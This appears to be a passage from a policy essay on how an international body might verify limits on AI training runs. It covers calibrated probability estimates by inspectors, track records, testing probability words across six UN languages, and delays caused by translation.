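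A probability can express how strongly the evidence supports a claim about a single event, even though the developer either exceeded the limit or did not. Inspectors can often divide the question into parts and compare some of them with known cases, as in the example of the 50,000 chips. They can also practise on past cases with known answers, which would show whether their 90% estimates are right about 90% of the time. A past training run leaves purchase records and electricity bills, so it is easier to assess than the future loss of control for which the Panel declined to give a probability.

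A body's record would be hard to judge, because real findings would be rare and the truth might never come out. A body that was right in only 70% of the cases it called "very likely" would still have about a 15% chance of being right in at least nine out of ten, which would look like a good record. Practice cases are also easier than real ones, because nobody with a state's resources is trying to hide the answer. In the worked example, the 97% probability that the chips were working on one model is mostly judgment, and multiplying it by 95% makes the result look more exact than it is. When an estimate rests mainly on such judgments, "no estimate" may be the honest finding, even if it frustrates the states that asked for the inspection.

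Finally, working in six languages takes time. The reader tests are the smaller problem, because researchers would run them once, before any case. At the Illinois experiment's rate of $10 each, paying 1,500 participants would cost $15,000. Staff and translation would cost more, but far less than an inspection programme. If Chatham House is right that an agreement may come only in a crisis, negotiators will have no time to test words. The UN panel could test a scale now and use it in its next annual report.

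One round of tests may not be enough, however. Arabic speakers in Morocco may read a term differently from those in Iraq, as may Chinese speakers in Beijing and Singapore, so the tests would need larger samples. But officials are busy and hard to recruit, and some governments may not let theirs take part.

The delay in each case is more serious. Colleagues already revise UN translators' work much less than in 2019, and the UN may not have enough people for a line-by-line check in six languages. A developer could finish a training run while reviewers were still comparing texts. Releasing one page first would shorten the wait to days, but the accused state could then complain that it had to respond before it could read the evidence in its own language.
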